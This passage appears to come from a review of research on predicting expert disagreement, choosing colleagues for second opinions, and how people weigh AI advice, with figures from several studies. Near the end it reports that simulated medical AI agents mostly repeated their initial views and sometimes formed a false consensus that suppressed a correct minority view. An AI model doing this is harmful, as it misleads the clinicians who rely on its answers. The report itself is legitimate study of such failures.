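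Training a classifier on doctors' grades and measuring how spread out its predictions are overstates disagreement when the doctors have information that the model isn't given. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have images that look the same but different medical histories, and every doctor gives the first group a 1 and the second a 3. The classifier is given only the images, so it predicts each grade with a probability of 0.5. Two grades drawn at random from that prediction differ half the time, even though the doctors agree about every patient.

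The general result measures disagreement with the score 1 − Σ p_l², where p_l is the share of doctors who give grade l. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ. Because it is concave, the score for the average of several patients' grade shares is at least as high as the average of their separate scores. A model trained directly on each patient's disagreement score avoids this upward bias, and in the example it would learn a score of zero.

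Raghu and colleagues found that direct prediction did only slightly better than the best classifier on real images. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a disputed image above an undisputed one, was 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the classifier.

They also used a smaller set of images that many specialists had graded separately and for which three doctors had agreed on a grade after discussion. Direct prediction was again slightly better at finding images where the majority grade differed from the agreed one (81.0% against 79.0%). This is some evidence that predicted disagreement marks cases where an ordinary reading may be wrong.

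Direct prediction requires at least two grades on many images, but the graders can be anonymous. The methods in *Doubting AI Predictions* need only one judgement per case, as long as the records name the person who made it. A hospital with both kinds of record could use direct prediction to choose which cases get a second opinion and influence to choose which colleague to ask.

### Inferring one expert's answer from another's

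In *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) use the first expert's answer to infer what a second expert would say about the same case. The first answer can contain information that is missing from the recorded features. If a radiologist unexpectedly calls a patient back because of something in the image, a colleague with similar habits might well notice it too.

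Their model starts with a separate set of label probabilities for each expert. To simulate an answer, it adds a random number to the logarithm of each label's probability and picks the label with the highest total. Experts in the same group share these random numbers, which stand for unrecorded details of the case. After the first expert answers, the model keeps only the random numbers that would have produced that answer and uses them to simulate the second expert's answer.

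Suppose expert A says yes to cases like this one 60% of the time and expert B says yes 70% of the time. If they belong to the same group, B says yes whenever A does, and also in a quarter of the cases where A says no. So if A says yes, B's chance of saying yes rises from 70% to 100%, and if A says no, it falls to 25%. If they belong to different groups, B's chance stays at 70% whatever A says.

The test used 20,426 predictions by 114 people on 1,560 images. These people were lay annotators who had sorted everyday photographs into ten classes, although the paper calls them experts. The researchers left out images on which everyone agreed. They compared their model with individual models, both alone and combined with a record of how each person's answers correlated with other people's. The table shows how often each method correctly inferred the second person's answer.

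| Method | All pairs | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | 66.8% | 79.9% | 45.1% |
| Individual models alone | 48.9% | 51.3% | 45.1% |
| Individual models plus the first answer | 62.0% | 66.0% | 55.2% |

The whole advantage comes from pairs in the same group. The simpler combination did ten points better for pairs from different groups, and someone looking for a dissenter will often need a person from a different group.

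The method also doesn't directly fit the design of *Doubting AI Predictions*, because the first answer in that design comes from the pooled model. The model calculates its answer from the recorded features, so the answer contains no information about what those features leave out. The method would become useful if the person deciding the case recorded a judgement first.

### Handing over the decision

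A system that learns to defer answers some cases itself and passes others to a person, whose answer is final. *Doubting AI Predictions* contrasts this "division of labor" with high-stakes work, where a person decides every case and the AI only advises.

Recent systems choose among several experts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that this can make the AI's own predictions worse, because the system must also learn which expert to trust. They address this by picking out one reliable expert during training, which makes the problem almost as simple as deferring to a single person.

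One experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer from an expert and 0.05 for any consultation. Under this rule, an expert who differs from the AI has value only if that expert is also more likely to be right. The rule also requires known right answers, which an archive of expert judgements may not contain.

### Three experiments on film reviews

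In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin tested how people respond to second opinions. They cite *Doubting AI Predictions* for the idea that advisers who oppose the AI more often might improve accuracy more.

Participants recruited online judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 15 of the reviews. The second opinions came from other online workers, who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers selected three workers who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time), three who agreed about half the time, and three who agreed least (30%).

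In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people saw a second opinion on every review and others saw none. Second opinions from all three sets of workers reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and both effects tended to be larger when the workers disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

Among workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by only 6.1, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The net effect works out to a loss of about 1.6 points in accuracy (0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1). With effects of this size, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

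In the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 516 participants that the second opinions came from another AI. This made no significant difference to how participants used the opinions. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than the control group, and none was significantly more accurate.

In the third experiment, 336 participants either saw no second opinions or had to click a button to see one. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, while over-reliance and accuracy didn't change significantly. Fewer than four in ten of them ever clicked it, so the researchers matched those who did with similar people in the control group.

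The 31 people who consulted workers who usually agreed with the AI followed it on 47% of the reviews it got wrong, compared with 61% for the people they were matched with. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly, and their accuracy was 73% against 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 44 people who consulted frequent dissenters also reduced their over-reliance, but their under-reliance rose significantly.

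This result is promising for letting people choose when to ask, but it is not firm. The comparison was exploratory, and 31 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate rise in under-reliance. People who click may also differ from their matches in ways that age, education and the other recorded traits do not capture, such as how much they already doubt the AI. The main tests also treat each person's decisions as independent, which tends to make p-values too small. The large effects in the first experiment would probably remain significant after a correction, but the weaker findings might not.

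### Were the dissenters worth hearing?

The experiments are evidence against showing people a frequent dissenter on every case. They are a weaker test of the approach in *Doubting AI Predictions*, which proposes choosing a dissenter for each case from among trained experts. The participants were lay people who spent about five to eight seconds on each review, and the second opinion they saw was only the word "positive" or "negative", with no reasons.

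The frequent dissenters also did worse than random guessing. They agreed with the AI on 31% of the reviews it got right and 27% of those it got wrong, so they were right on only 42% of all reviews, compared with 72% for the workers who usually agreed with the AI. The harm from frequent dissenters may therefore come more from their poor advice than from dissent itself. A competent radiologist who reads one kind of image differently from most colleagues could be much more useful.

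### Committing to an answer first

A system that gives second opinions only on request depends on people wanting them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them. Everyone could also mark findings on which they would want a colleague's opinion.

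Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. They revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. They also seemed less interested in a colleague's view when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%, respectively.

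The evidence for this difference is weak. The last two figures have standard errors of 6 and 7 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. The requests were also hypothetical and covered only about 1% of all findings. Still, the results suggest that asking people to commit first may protect them from an AI's mistakes but also make them less open to a colleague's view.

Radiologists may rely too much on the AI when it agrees with them on a wrong answer. When both reported a finding, radiologists wanted a second opinion only 1% of the time if they had seen the AI's answers from the start and 3% if they had answered before seeing them. A tool that waits for a request would seldom help in such cases, which is a reason for it to suggest a colleague unprompted.

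### What a disagreement tells the user

Choosing a colleague because they are likely to disagree makes their disagreement less informative. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a randomly chosen colleague disagrees with it on 20% of the cases it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. The AI is then wrong in 14 of their 30 disagreements, or about 47%. If an expert picked for dissent disagrees on 90% of the cases the AI gets right and all of those it gets wrong, the AI is wrong in 20 of 92 disagreements, or about 22%.

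| Second opinion from | Disagrees when AI is right | Disagrees when AI is wrong | Chance that AI is wrong, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colleague | 16 cases | 14 cases | 14/30 = 47% |
| Expert picked for dissent | 72 cases | 20 cases | 20/92 = 22% |

The chance of an AI error is 20% before anyone gives a second opinion. Disagreement from a random colleague raises it to 47%, but disagreement from the picked expert raises it only to 22%. Under Bayes' rule, a disagreement multiplies the starting odds of an error, 1 to 4, by the rate of disagreement when the AI is wrong divided by the rate when it is right. That ratio is 3.5 for the random colleague and 1.1 for the picked expert.

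The film-review experiments show the same pattern in real data. The AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews. Based on the agreement rates in *Does More Advice Help?*, the chance of an error rose to about 43% when a worker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, but only to about 26% when a frequent dissenter did.

Participants didn't seem to make this distinction. In the first experiment, a disagreement from any of the three sets of workers lowered their odds of following the AI by 61% to 75%, compared with people who saw no second opinion. They reacted strongly even when the disagreement was almost useless as a sign of error. The researchers hadn't told them how the workers were selected, though they could have noticed how often the second opinions differed from the AI's.

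If a hospital uses a tool that picks dissenters, the user should know how it chose the colleague. A user who is told only that "Dr Smith disagrees" may treat the disagreement as if it came from a random colleague. The useful information has to come from Dr Smith's reasons, such as a shadow that the user overlooked. *Does More Advice Help?* also recommends giving the reasons behind a second opinion, but the mixed results for AI explanations suggest that reasons can persuade people without making them more accurate.

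Agreement from the picked expert would be much more informative. In the illustration, the expert agrees with the AI on only eight cases, and the AI is right on all of them. But this assumes that the expert always objects when the AI is wrong. That is doubtful, because dissenters were missed in the test on cervical images.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, but that contradictions take the expert time to resolve. They recommend giving advice selectively. In the illustration, the picked expert disagrees with the AI on 92 of 100 cases, and the AI is right on 72 of those. The random colleague disagrees with the AI on 30.

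The calculation assumes that each case has a right answer. When a case has none, a dissenting opinion can still be worth hearing because it shows that experts disagree.

### Second opinions from AI

Another AI would be a cheaper source of second opinions than a colleague. In the second film-review experiment, people responded similarly to opinions labelled as human and opinions labelled as AI. Humans had written all of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI would have offered a different view.

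A study of scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers can raise new issues, but that they repeat one another more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some from human reviewers and some from three AI models. No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the issues that the AI models found. But the criticisms from two different AI models overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. A second AI is therefore a poor substitute for a colleague if the first prediction came from a similar model.

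Imitating particular colleagues may not solve this. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models answer as individual experts by giving them the experts' writing, including their doctoral dissertations, but the imitations varied little. Models from different companies varied more. When three such models labelled 825 utterances that experts had also labelled, accuracy fell as the models disagreed more. Disagreement between models could help decide when to ask a human expert, but not which expert to ask.

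Letting AI systems discuss a case can hide the differences between them. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 simulated medical consultations in which several AI agents played different roles. An automated auditor found that in 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 5%, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. A tool meant to expose disagreement should show the separate opinions as well as any final answer.

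Extra AI-written analysis doesn't necessarily help people weigh a recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analyses to an AI's recommendation didn't significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw the analyses together or one after another.

How well expert disagreement can be predicted also seems to depend on the task. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tried to predict disagreement between physicians evaluating answers to open-ended medical questions. Its best model had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.78 for the retinal images. The models used simple features, such as answer length, and numerical representations of the text, so a richer model might do better. Rating cervical images is closer to the retinal task, which makes it a relatively favourable setting for predicting disagreement.
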